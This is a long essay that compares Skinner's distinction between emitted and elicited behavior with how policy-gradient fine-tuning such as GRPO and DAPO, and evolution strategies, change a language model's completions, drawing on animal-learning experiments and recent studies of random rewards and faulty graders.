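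But Skinner used response rate to measure an operant's strength, and a response can be an operant without it. In his 1937 reply, Skinner dated the study of operant behavior to Thorndike's work of 1898, which used discrete trials. As *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts, Thorndike shut young cats in boxes with various latches, and a cat that worked the latch got out and reached some food. The experimenter started every trial, so he controlled when a cat could respond. If those escapes were operants, the trainer's control over when the model may respond doesn't make its completions respondents.

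One remaining difference is that a cat in a puzzle box does many things before it works the latch, and nobody prompts each movement. The nearest counterpart is a model's behavior within a long completion. Suppose a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens and rechecks its arithmetic six times. Nobody supplies a new prompt between tokens, so the rechecks have a rate that comes from the model's own output, 1.2 per thousand tokens. Counting per token makes more sense than per minute, because a faster computer would raise the rate per minute without any change in the model.

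Long-running agents come closer still to a free operant. An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time passing it the results of its earlier actions, such as web searches or emails. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* contrasts agents with traditional models because agents can have memories and plan ahead, and because reflecting on their own output in loops "can lead to actions at their own initiative". Suppose an agent manages a shop's stock for a day and checks a supplier's prices forty times, mostly without a message from anyone. An observer could plot the checks on a cumulative record, as Skinner plotted presses, and see whether the line is steeper after training that rewarded checking.

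The program still has to make each call. If it calls the model once a minute, and the model either acts or replies that it will wait, the day consists of 1,440 discrete trials and the program's timetable limits the rate. If the model can also set the time of the next call, it controls the pace much as a rat does. Having text present at every call doesn't set the model apart, since Skinner's rats had the lever in front of them throughout. Agents of this kind therefore largely overcome the objection about rate, but not the argument from determinism, because the text at each call still fixes the probabilities of acting and waiting, and at temperature zero it fixes which of the two happens.

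### Konorski and Miller's dog

The closest historical parallel to a prompt whose completion is rewarded comes from the dispute in which Skinner introduced the word "operant". The dispute began with Skinner (1935), which still treated the lever press as a reflex elicited by the lever. In what he then called Type I conditioning, a stimulus elicits a response, food follows, and the reflex becomes stronger. He considered a light that signals when pressing produces food to be only one component of the whole stimulus, so he called the relation between the light and pressing a "pseudo-conditioned reflex".

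Konorski and Miller (1937) answered with an experiment on a dog in a stand. A weak electric shock made the dog raise a leg, and they fed it whenever the leg went up. Skinner's scheme implied that the reflex from shock to leg would grow stronger. Instead, after a few feedings, the dog began to raise its leg without a shock as soon as it was in the experimental situation.

Konorski and Miller described two ways to continue the experiment. If the experimenter feeds the dog every time it raises its leg, it raises its leg as often as it can and the shock becomes unnecessary. If the experimenter feeds it only when the movement follows a shock, the dog eventually stops raising its leg without a shock, and its response to the shock also weakens. They attributed this weakening to Pavlovian conditioning, in which the shock becomes a signal for food and this inhibits the dog's defensive reaction to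 it.

Konorski and Miller concluded that food had created a new reflex, in which the whole experimental situation replaced the shock as the stimulus. At first the situation itself becomes a signal for food. Because food comes only when the leg goes up, only the situation combined with the feel of the movement remains a signal. The dog then starts to make the movement whenever it is in the situation. The shock served only to produce the movement, and the experimenter could equally well lift the paw by hand. They thought Skinner had missed the substitution because his lever was both the original stimulus and the most prominent part of the situation.

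Skinner gave up the idea that the lever elicits the press, now calling it "inconvenient and impracticable", and applied his new category to the dog. He argued that when the shock produces the flexion and food follows, the food is as closely tied to the shock as to the flexion, so the sequence fits neither Type S nor Type R. The shock may come to make the dog salivate, but that is Type S conditioning of a different response. He saw no reason to expect Type R conditioning as well. "Nothing is to be gained in such a case", he wrote, because the dog already lifts its leg at every shock and gets food every time, so the sequence cannot become more efficient.

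Skinner then had to explain why the dog began to raise its leg without the shock. He assumed that it had two similar movements, a strong reflex to the shock and a weak operant that occasionally occurred without it. In his account, the shock brought out both at once, their effects added together, and food strengthened the operant until it could occur alone. As evidence, he pointed out that the movement does eventually occur without the shock, and that an experimenter can condition it without ever using a shock, though less conveniently. Both facts also fit Konorski and Miller's account, so they don't show that a hidden operant was present during the shocked trials.

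### A rewarded prompt in the same form

A prompt that almost always produces the same answer can play the role of the shock. Suppose that, before any reward training, a model answers "17 + 25 =" with 42 in 999 samples out of 1,000. The checker returns 1 almost every time, so the reward follows the prompt about as regularly as it follows the answer. By Skinner's 1937 reasoning, this sequence fits neither type of conditioning. His remark that nothing is to be gained also applies, because GRPO makes no change when all completions in a group earn the same reward.

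Fine-tuning resembles Konorski and Miller's second procedure, because the software rewards only responses that follow the prompt, but the outcome is different. Their procedure weakened the dog's response to the shock, whereas in fine-tuning a completion with a positive advantage tends to become more probable after its prompt. Skinner's 1935 scheme wrongly predicted the same strengthening for the dog. Under that scheme, one could accept that prompts elicit completions and still say that rewards condition them, because Type I was the strengthening of an elicited response. Elicitation became an objection only with the 1937 definition.

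A likely reason for the different outcomes is that the dog also learned that the shock meant food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* argues that no operant procedure can exclude such learning. Fine-tuning also pairs the prompt with the reward, but the update need not store that pairing. GRPO calculates a new baseline from each group and changes only the probabilities of completions. PPO's second network learns how much reward to expect after a prompt, which is close to a Pavlovian association. However, the software uses this estimate to calculate advantages, and it has no counterpart to the dog's defensive reaction, which the signal for food inhibited.

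### Whether the prompt fixes the response

A prompt can reliably precede one answer without eliciting it. Skinner called discriminative stimuli "practically inevitable after conditioning", but a stimulus can be necessary for a response without forcing it, as a letter is for a reply. In a footnote, he described a dog that receives a continuous shock to its tail until it lifts its left foreleg. After training, the dog lifts the leg whenever the shock comes on, which looks like a reflex. Skinner classed it as a false reflex because the end of the shock reinforces the movement, and he warned that treating it as a true one would cause "the greatest confusion".

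Skinner's remark is about control gained "after conditioning", so this reply applies only to the control that a prompt gains through reward training. A base model's completions already depend on the prompt before the model receives any reward, so reward training can't have produced that dependence.

Skinner's 1935 paper suggests how to tell the two kinds of control apart. He imagined two cases in which an animal flexes its leg when a light comes on. In one, flexing in the light has brought a reinforcer such as food. In the other, the light has regularly preceded a shock to the foot. Even if the movements look identical, the experimenter can ask how each relation arose and which later event maintains it. An omission procedure tests what maintains the response by canceling the reward whenever the response occurs. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*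 describes an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed only if the pigeon had not pecked the key. All ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck anyway, and nine kept pecking, so the grain was not reinforcing their pecks.

The equivalent for a language model would be a checker that returns 0 for 42 and 1 for every other answer. Whenever a group of completions contained both 42 and another answer, the update would make 42 less probable, as expected of an operant. But if the prompt made 42 so probable that no other answer ever came up, every completion would score 0 and the weights would not change. The model would keep answering 42 because there was no difference in reward, whereas the pigeons kept pecking despite one. The outcome depends on how much probability the prompt leaves for other answers at the training temperature.

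## The case that the distinction between emitted and elicited behavior is unsound

The dispute over prompts assumes that a response must be either emitted or elicited. Some behavior analysts reject that choice, and Skinner himself eventually dropped "emitted". He reviewed his terms in "The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty", a late retrospective excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*. A reflex was "elicited" in the old sense of drawn out. To mark the difference, he had called operant behavior "evoked", meaning called out, and also "emitted". He had later defended "emitted" by pointing out that a hot filament emits light although the light was never in the filament. In the retrospective, however, he wrote, "An operant response was not emitted; it simply occurred." Malone (1999) made the same point in the title of his review of *Recent Issues*, *Operants Were Never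 "Emitted," Feeling Is Doing*.

Skinner objected to the suggestion that behavior is stored in the organism before it comes out. In another late essay, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 6* (2020), he called that view primitive and conceded that the word "emitted" might slightly suggest it. In another passage that the Foundation excerpts from the retrospective, he still held that an operant is stronger when stimuli that accompanied its earlier reinforcement are present. He did not go back to saying that stimuli force operants.

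His revised wording suits a language model in one respect. Apart from memorized passages, the weights contain no finished answers, and a completion comes into existence only as the software samples its tokens. But saying that a completion "simply occurred" doesn't settle whether the prompt forced it. Critics of the distinction go further and argue that no behavior was ever free of stimuli in the way "emitted" suggested.

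### How operants came to seem free of stimuli

In *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, the psychologists Matthew Lewon and Michael Domjan trace the idea of emitted behavior to Skinner's wish for a science that was not based on reflexes. In 1938 he classed behavior as operant when an observer could detect no stimulus causing it. A textbook by Keller and Schoenfeld likewise called responses emitted when they occur "more or less independently of identifiable stimuli". But a stimulus can cause a response without anyone having identified it. Skinner acknowledged this in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), where he called spontaneity "negative evidence", a sign that the current explanation is weak.

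Lewon and Domjan think Skinner left out part of Thorndike's law of effect when he adopted it. Thorndike had said that a response followed by satisfaction becomes "more firmly connected to the situation". Skinner kept the increase in the response but not its connection to the situation. Yet nobody can specify a response without specifying some of its surroundings, because a peck at a key happens in front of that key, with its particular look and position. Some researchers tried to avoid this problem by having rats push a single rod either left or right, so that both responses involved the same box and the same object. Even then, each direction exposed the rat to different spatial cues. Domjan concludes that anyone who accepts the three-term contingency has given up the idea that operants are emitted.

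On this view, an operant appears spontaneous because stimuli control it before an observer notices their control. That control begins as soon as reinforcement starts, before the experimenter arranges any discrimination. Early in training, though, the response also occurs in many places that share some feature with the original one, so the observer sees it come and go without an obvious cause. The observer notices the control only after further training narrows it to the features that reliably accompany reinforcement.

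Respondents are also less rigid than Skinner supposed. With experience, an animal's reaction to a conditioned stimulus comes to depend on the surroundings, and it often differs in form from the reaction to the food or shock itself. Lewon and Domjan therefore suggest replacing the two categories with a two-dimensional continuum based on how reliably a behavior follows certain antecedents and how far its consequences can modify it.

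If the distinction between emitted and elicited behavior is unsound, the fact that a prompt always precedes a completion is no reason to deny that completions are operants. The only real difference from a rat's lever press is that all the text preceding a completion is recorded, while a psychologist may not notice the smell or sound that set off the press.

The continuum is easy to apply to a model. Sampling a few hundred answers to a prompt lets us estimate how reliably one answer follows it, and training with a different checker shows how far that answer can change. A request to repeat a sentence would score high on the first measure, while a request for a story would score low because almost any opening could follow it. Prompts differ in degree here, which gives no reason to put all completions in a single category.

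### Pecks that the food did not depend on

The experiments behind this revision used the two responses on which Skinner had built his science, the pigeon's key peck and the rat's lever press. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins tested whether pigeons would learn to peck a key without the usual shaping. They lit the key and then delivered grain, whatever the bird did. Over two sessions of 80 trials each, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key, most of them for the first time between the twentieth and fortieth trials.

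Grain that happened to follow a peck could have reinforced pecking by accident, so Brown and Jenkins concentrated on each bird's first peck, which no earlier peck-and-grain sequence could explain. Pecking did not reliably appear in control groups where the grain came before the light, or where light and grain came at unrelated times. The first pecks thus depended on the light regularly preceding food.

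That still leaves open what keeps the pecking going afterwards. Williams and Williams answered this question with an omission experiment, in which pigeons pecked even though each peck canceled the grain. Lewon and Domjan add two supporting results. Birds that had previously earned grain by pecking slowed only slightly when pecks began to cancel it, and they kept pecking for more than a thousand trials. The omission procedure came from Sheffield's work on salivation, in which a dog named Vicki kept salivating through 800 trials even though salivating lost her the food.

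Rats behave similarly. Peterson and colleagues extended a lit lever into the box for fifteen seconds and then delivered the reward, again without requiring any response. The rats came to approach and handle the lever. They licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, and mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was electrical brain stimulation. A switch on the lever might count both as responses, but the form of the behavior depended on the type of reward.

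The pecking is somewhat sensitive to its consequences. Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, cites later work by Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, who found conditions under which the omission contingency reduced pecking to low levels. He also describes his own experiment, in which pecking first produced food, then canceled it, then produced it again within one session. Canceling the food stopped one pigeon's pecking completely and barely affected another's. Birds under the omission contingency often peck beside the key, which doesn't cancel the food.

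These results are good evidence that the form of a response doesn't reveal what type of conditioning produced it. Nobody can classify a language model's answer "42" as emitted or elicited by looking at it, or by noting that it follows a prompt. The results are weaker evidence against the distinction itself. Williams and Williams could conclude that grain was not reinforcing the pecks only because they had separated the relation between light and grain from the relation between peck and grain.

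### Strengthening a response or strengthening control over it

If every response has antecedents, reinforcement may strengthen the environment's control of responding rather than responding itself. Donahoe, Palmer and Burgos (1997) defend this account in *The S‐R Issue* and argue that Skinner's own aim of analysing behavior moment by moment requires it. They hold that reinforcement selects relations between environment and behavior.

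Donahoe (2014) gives the reasoning in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*. An animal is always sensing stimuli and always behaving, so the food in Pavlov's procedure follows some behavior as well as the tone, and the food in Skinner's procedure follows some stimuli as well as the lever press. When the food arrives, the animal cannot tell which procedure it is in, so whatever happens in its nervous system at that moment must be the same in both. The procedures lead to different results only over many trials, because in Pavlov's the same stimulus precedes the food each time while the behavior varies, and in Skinner's the same behavior precedes it while the stimuli vary.

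Donahoe's group also simulated this with artificial neural networks, so their work bears more closely on language models than most behavior analysis does. According to the abstract of their 1993 paper, reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, operants in the network "are not elicited", but the network lets the environment guide them. The effect of one stimulus depends on which others are acting at the same time. The same is true in language models, where the token "25" pushes the output one way after "17 +" and another way after "December". On this view, a fixed mapping from the whole input to the output doesn't amount to elicitation, because no single part of the input has a fixed effect.

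None of these works discusses large language models, but a toy language model can make the choice between strengthening a response and strengthening control exact. Suppose each answer's score is the sum of two adjustable numbers, one that applies after every prompt and one that applies only after a particular prompt. Four answers start at 25% each. The model draws 42 after "17 + 25 =", with an advantage of 1, and the software takes a policy-gradient step of size 1. Both numbers for 42 rise by 0.75, and both numbers for each other answer fall by 0.25. The probability of 42 after this prompt rises to about 71%. After a different prompt with the same four candidate answers, it rises only to about 48%, because only the general numbers have changed.

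So the update has strengthened the response whatever the context, which accounts for the rise from 25% to 48%. It has also brought the response under the prompt's control, which accounts for the further rise to 71%. A real network doesn't separate the two effects so cleanly, because all prompts share the weights, but a researcher can still measure both by checking how probable the rewarded completion has become after unrelated prompts. In a reply to their critics, also on Behaviorist Book Club, Donahoe and his colleagues wrote that reinforcers "most commonly alter the control of responses by their antecedents", which doesn't rule out the first effect.

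Their theory fits less well on what makes a reinforcer work. Donahoe starts from *blocking*, the finding that a new stimulus gains little control if it is added to one that already predicts food. He explains it by proposing that a reinforcer must evoke a change in behavior. If the old stimulus already makes the animal salivate, the food doesn't change the animal's behavior, so the new stimulus gains no control. For support he cites an experiment on swallowing, which begins several hundred milliseconds after liquid enters the mouth. That delay let the experimenters vary the timing of a signal relative to both the swallow and the liquid. Conditioning occurred whenever the signal came before or during the swallow, regardless of its timing relative to the liquid.

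GRPO should produce something like blocking. If a prompt already yields 42 every time and a developer adds "please", all completions earn the same reward, so the weights do not change and "please" gains no control over the answer. But the reason is different, because the update is zero when the rewards are equal, and the reward never evokes behavior from the model the way liquid evokes swallowing. By Donahoe's criterion, such evoked behavior is the most important event.

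### Situations that induce activities

Baum wants to drop the concept of reinforcement, which he calls "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect", and replace it with three others. *Allocation* is how an animal divides its time among activities. *Induction* is the tendency of certain events, such as food or a shock, to bring on certain activities in a given setting. *Contingency* is a link between an activity and such an event. Induction is looser than elicitation because the activity need not closely follow the event that induces it.

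Baum's evidence includes pigeons that received food every twelve seconds without having to do anything. They flapped their wings and approached the window wall early in each interval, then stopped well before the next food arrived, so the food can't have strengthened those activities by following them closely. Baum also relies on a 1958 experiment in which Reid trained rats, pigeons and students to respond for food or tokens, then withheld these until the responding died out. On the third day Reid gave a single free piece of food or a token, and a burst of responses followed. If food worked by strengthening what came before it, it should not have revived a response that hadn't just occurred. Baum argues that food had become a signal for the activity that used to produce it.

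In Baum's terms, a discriminative stimulus induces an allocation, which also describes a prompt well. In his example, a student who studies for an extra hour must take it from sleep, meals or something else, because the day has only 24 hours. The softmax imposes the same constraint on a model, since the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1 and one can rise only if others fall. On this reading, a prompt induces a division of probability among many completions, rather than eliciting one or merely preceding it, and the software then draws one of them. It would be odd to ask which minute of studying a library had caused, and whether an individual completion was emitted is similarly unimportant.

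The other half of Baum's theory has no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. Baum argues that a contingency works because it makes pressing a food-related activity, after which food induces pressing. The reward for a completion is a number in the training software, and the model never receives it as input unless somebody writes it into a later prompt. Reid's free food revived pressing, but a free reward therefore could not revive an answer that training had suppressed. Baum also traces the power of inducing events to natural selection, since animals that ignored food left fewer descendants, but a language model has no such ancestry.

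Most behavior analysts accept that context matters, but many still find reinforcement useful. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, study the kind of activities that Baum emphasizes and still treat reinforcement as the main mechanism. Palmer (2021), in *On Response Strength and the Concept of Response Classes*, defends response strength against critics who, like Baum, prefer to analyze behavior over long stretches of time. He adds that strength can't simply be equated with conductivity in the nervous system, because competing behaviors also matter. Similarly, a token's probability in a language model depends on the scores of all the other tokens as well as its own.

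Baum regards his approach and the traditional one as different paradigms, and says people choose between them by plausibility and elegance. If he is right, no experiment will settle the matter. That may be a fair position for animals. But anyone can inspect a language model's update rule, which raises or lowers the probability of particular completions according to the reward that followed them. Describing that without some notion of strengthening would be strained.

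### Which relation the reward depends on

A defender of Skinner can give up the word "emitted" and keep Skinner's 1937 question of whether the reinforcer depends on the response or only on the stimulus. The critics need this question too. Donahoe accepts that the two procedures differ in which relation stays constant, and Lewon and Domjan include sensitivity to consequences as a dimension of their continuum. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* recommends the omission contingency to distinguish responses that a stimulus elicits or induces from emitted ones.

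Another defense of the distinction doesn't depend on whether a stimulus was present. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* interprets Skinner's division as one of flexibility. Ideally, an experimenter can train any of a range of operants with any of a variety of reinforcers. Learning in the isolated spinal cord fails this standard, because the same outcome can't train the leg both to bend and to stretch. Completions come closer to meeting it, at least in the choice of response. If a checker returned 1 for 43 instead of 42, the same procedure could raise the probability of 43, provided that the model sometimes produced it.

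The mathematics of the policy gradient makes the question about dependence precise. For a fixed prompt x, the direction ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the model's completions, so the average update is a covariance:

E[ (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ] = Cov( r(x, y), ∇ log π(y | x) )

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. In reward-based fine-tuning, the two quantities are the reward and the direction of parameter change that makes each completion more probable. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* explains animal learning in a similar way. When a behavior and food vary together, the animal comes to spend more of its time on that behavior. The paper treats the notion of strength as superfluous.

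If the reward depends only on the prompt, every completion of that prompt receives the same reward, so reward and completion do not covary. Brown and Jenkins's pigeons received grain after the light whatever they did, yet they began to peck. If a model received a reward of 1 after a prompt whatever it answered, its answers would not change on average, and under GRPO no single update would change them. Policy-gradient training therefore lacks the Pavlovian learning that complicates work with pigeons. An engineer could reintroduce it by letting PPO's reward-predicting network share layers with the model, because training that network to predict reward after a prompt would then change weights that also produce the completions.

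A researcher can test this directly because a model, unlike a pigeon, can be copied exactly. One copy gets ordinary training. For the other, the software randomly shuffles the rewards within each group of completions before computing the advantages. Both copies see the same prompts, and each group keeps its total reward, but in the second copy the reward no longer depends on which answer the model gave. If a quarter of a group's answers are correct, each completion in that copy has a one-in-four chance of an advantage of about 1.73 and a three-in-four chance of about −0.58, so its expected advantage is zero.

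The cancellation is exact only for the first step on each batch. Clipping limits increases and decreases in probability at different points, so later steps can cause drift even when the rewards are random. The first copy should therefore be compared with the shuffled copy rather than with a model that had no reward training. If 42 becomes more probable in the first copy than in the second, the difference is due to the reward's dependence on the response. The test requires the model to give different answers to the same prompt, because if every answer in a group is 42, all the rewards are equal and shuffling them changes nothing.

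## Whether learning requires completions to vary under a fixed prompt

GRPO cannot learn from a group of identical answers, and a prompt with only two possible answers shows why. The average policy-gradient update for that prompt is equal in size to the variance of the answer, so it is zero when the answer never varies.

### One prompt with two answers

Suppose a model can answer "17 + 25 =" only with 42 or 32, and the checker returns 1 for 42 and 0 for 32. Let p be the probability of 42 and let z be the score for 42 minus the score for 32, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises the log-probability of 42 at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of 32 at a rate of p. To get the expected gradient on z, we weight each slope by how often the answer occurs and what it earns:

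p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.25 the gradient, p(1 − p), is 0.1875. One step of size 1 moves z from about −1.10 to about −0.91, which raises p to about 0.287. The gradient is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It equals the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If a model always gives the same answer, the variance and the gradient are both zero, so the reward cannot change the model.

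A baseline doesn't change the average contribution. With b = 0.25, each sample of 42 contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and each sample of 32 contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Samples of the wrong answer, 32, now contribute too, because making 32 less likely makes 42, the only alternative, more likely. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the contributions again average 0.1875.

If the reward is r₁ for 42 and r₀ for 32, the expected gradient is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), so any amount common to both rewards cancels out. The same is true for any number of answers. Each completion's reward is the prompt's mean reward plus a remainder that depends on the completion, and the mean contributes nothing to the average update. Subtracting the mean also removes its effect on individual updates. This leaves only the remainder, which reflects the dependence of reward on response that Skinner required for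 operant conditioning.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, applies the same reasoning to grading errors. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The group baseline removes the 0.2 that both receive, so the model learns from a difference of 0.7 instead of the 1 it would get from a checker that made no errors. This difference, called J, is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

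GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group this is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected gradient on z becomes √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.43 at p = 0.25. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting path of p over time and finds that if p is 0 or 1, it stays there. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a correct answer can be so rare that the software never samples it.

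### Groups in which every completion earns the same reward

Training software estimates the average reward from a small group of completions. Two correct completions out of eight give the same advantages as one out of four, +1.73 and −0.58, but if none or all are correct, every advantage is zero. At p = 0.25, a group of eight contains no correct completion about 10% of the time. At p = 0.01, this happens about 92% of the time, and the eight completions then leave the model unchanged.

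Skinner's rats pressed less when pressing stopped bringing food, but when eight wrong answers to a prompt all score 0, GRPO does not make them less probable, because none is below the group's mean. A zero lowers a completion's probability only if another completion of the same prompt scored higher. Similarly, a reward raises a completion's probability only if another completion scored lower. Skinner remarked in 1937 that a single reinforcement can be enough to condition an operant, whereas a group containing one completion can never produce a GRPO update, because that completion's reward is the group's mean.

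Replacing the group's mean with a fixed baseline would not restore extinction. If every completion scores 0 against a baseline of 0.5, each update lowers the probability of the completion the model has just produced, but these changes cancel on average because the probabilities of all completions must add up to one. The model has no equivalent of a rat that stops pressing the lever and sits still, because it must produce some completion, even an empty one, and the checker scores that too.

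*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, filters out uniform groups through *dynamic sampling*. It samples 16 completions per prompt, discards prompts on which all or none are correct, and keeps sampling until it has 512 usable prompts. As training proceeds, the model fully solves more prompts, so without the filter a growing share of each batch would have no effect. With the base model Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 42% before dynamic sampling was added and 50% after. The filter was the last of several additions, so the experiment doesn't show what it would achieve alone.

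The filter is expensive because it discards completions that the software has already generated. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many samples it takes on average to obtain at least one success and one failure:

E[N] = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is about 4.3 samples at p = 0.25 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The denominator is the expected gradient from the two-answer example, so the plain policy gradient learns most slowly from the prompts that need the most sampling. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, found that 15.75% of its GRPO groups had identical rewards within the group. Resampling eliminated these groups and improved the results slightly, but it required 1.866 times as many samples and about 40% more training time per epoch, so the final system uses plain GRPO.

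There is also disagreement about whether the filter improves learning. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and runs with dynamic sampling then did worse than runs without it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only poor ones to compare. DAPO's filter discards whole prompts and keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, so this explanation would not apply to it.

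*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection: on hard prompts, the filter magnifies the push away from wrong answers much more than the push towards right ones. At p = 0.01, a wrong answer in a group of eight has about a 7% chance of appearing alongside a right one. Discarding the uniform groups therefore makes the average wrong answer's advantage about 15 times as large, while the average right answer's advantage hardly changes. These are averages per answer, however. Within each group the filter keeps, the advantages still add up to zero, so the total push down equals the total push up.

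### Fixed seeds and perturbed weights

Learning requires different answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't require true randomness. Software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the *seed*. If the prompt, weights, settings and seed are the same, and the hardware does its arithmetic identically, the completion is the same too. In the two-answer example, the generator might supply a number u between 0 and 1, and the software would return 42 if u is below p and 32 otherwise. When p is 0.25 and u is 0.27, the answer is 32. After one training step p is 0.287, and the same u gives 42.

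In this example, the prompt and seed together determine every answer, yet reward has changed which answer occurs. This weakens the argument from fixed mapping, since the prompt alone doesn't determine the answer. The seed isn't a stimulus in any ordinary sense, because the model never receives it as text.

Answers can also vary from one presentation of a prompt to the next without varying within a group. Suppose the temperature is zero and the model's top answer is 32 at 40%, followed by 42 at 35%. GRPO changes nothing, because every sample is 32. If the software instead compares each score with a fixed baseline of 0.5, it lowers the probability of 32 on each presentation until 42 becomes the top answer, scores 1 and becomes more likely. This update is not the true policy gradient, because the software doesn't sample from the probabilities it adjusts. Still, the model learns by trial and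 error while giving only one answer to the prompt at any given moment.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods that reinforcement learning can use in place of policy gradients, vary the weights instead of the tokens. The software makes many copies of the model, adds small random numbers to each copy's weights, and scores each copy's answers. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that accompanied high scores. If ε is the random change to a copy, s is its typical size and R is the copy's reward, the average direction of the update is

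E[ R ε ] / s

Each copy can answer at temperature zero, so it has exactly one answer per prompt. Suppose the model answers 42 whenever z is above zero and 32 otherwise, and z starts at −0.5. The original always answers 32, which is wrong. If the random changes to z follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of the copies have z above zero and answer 42. With enough copies, an update of step size 1 moves the original's z to about −0.15, and a second moves it to about 0.25. The original now always answers correctly, although each copy could give only one answer.

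Learning therefore doesn't require a single set of weights to produce different completions of the same prompt, but the copies' answers must still differ. If z started at −5, fewer than one copy in a million would answer 42, and if all the copies received the same reward, the update would average to zero. Policy gradients depend on the covariance of reward with the tokens drawn, while evolution strategies depend on its covariance with the changes to the weights.

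Evolution strategies are less clearly operant conditioning. The software discards the copy that gave a rewarded answer and changes the original model, which may never have given that answer. This is more like breeding from successful animals than training one. Rad and colleagues similarly describe GRPO as natural selection among completions, because completions with above-average scores become more probable, the way fitter types become more common in a population. But in GRPO the completions all come from one model, just as a rat's presses and pauses all come from one rat.

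### Rewards that ignore the completion

If only the response-dependent part of a reward matters, a model should learn nothing from random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Giving each completion a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content, raised it by 21.4 points.

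These gains depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama models, from Meta, and OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. When the probability of reward was zero, every completion earned the same score and the model did not change, which matches the simple prediction exactly.

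Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. As the model improved under random rewards, the share rose to as much as 95.6%. So the training made a useful existing behavior more common, even though the reward favored no behavior over another.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive for further increases. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restricts only its decreases. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping,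 the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The first version of the paper offered this account as a hypothesis, but the revised abstract of 2026 states it as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only sizes, not directions. Under random rewards, the larger part has no consistent direction and averages out, so a small but consistent bias could still outweigh it over many steps.

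Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit more from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong completions, so fewer are rewarded by luck. If n of G completions are correct, they calculate that random rewards reduce the correct completions' total advantage by n(G − n)/G on average, before normalization. But that is all the advantage they would have had under an accurate checker, so random rewards don't favor correct answers on average. The calculation can therefore explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

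A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test, and random updates might bring out memorized solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Memorization can't fully explain the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. In another experiment from that paper, the training questions were strings of random tokens. An OLMo-2 model's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never went above 23% without it.

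The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs. Selecting that run required grading the runs against correct answers, which brought back the information that the random rewards left out. Average gains avoid this problem but can mislead when accuracy starts low. A model at 20.5% can fall by at most 20.5 points but rise by up to 79.5, so random changes to the weights can raise the average. Neither point explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50%, improved under random rewards, and that improvement remains unexplained.

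Higher test accuracy after reward training therefore doesn't show that the reward's dependence on the response caused the improvement. Brown and Jenkins had the same problem with grain that happened to follow a peck. If the effects add up, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained would come from rewarding correct answers specifically. For most of the Llama and OLMo models, where random rewards achieved little, nearly all of the gain would come from rewarding correct answers.

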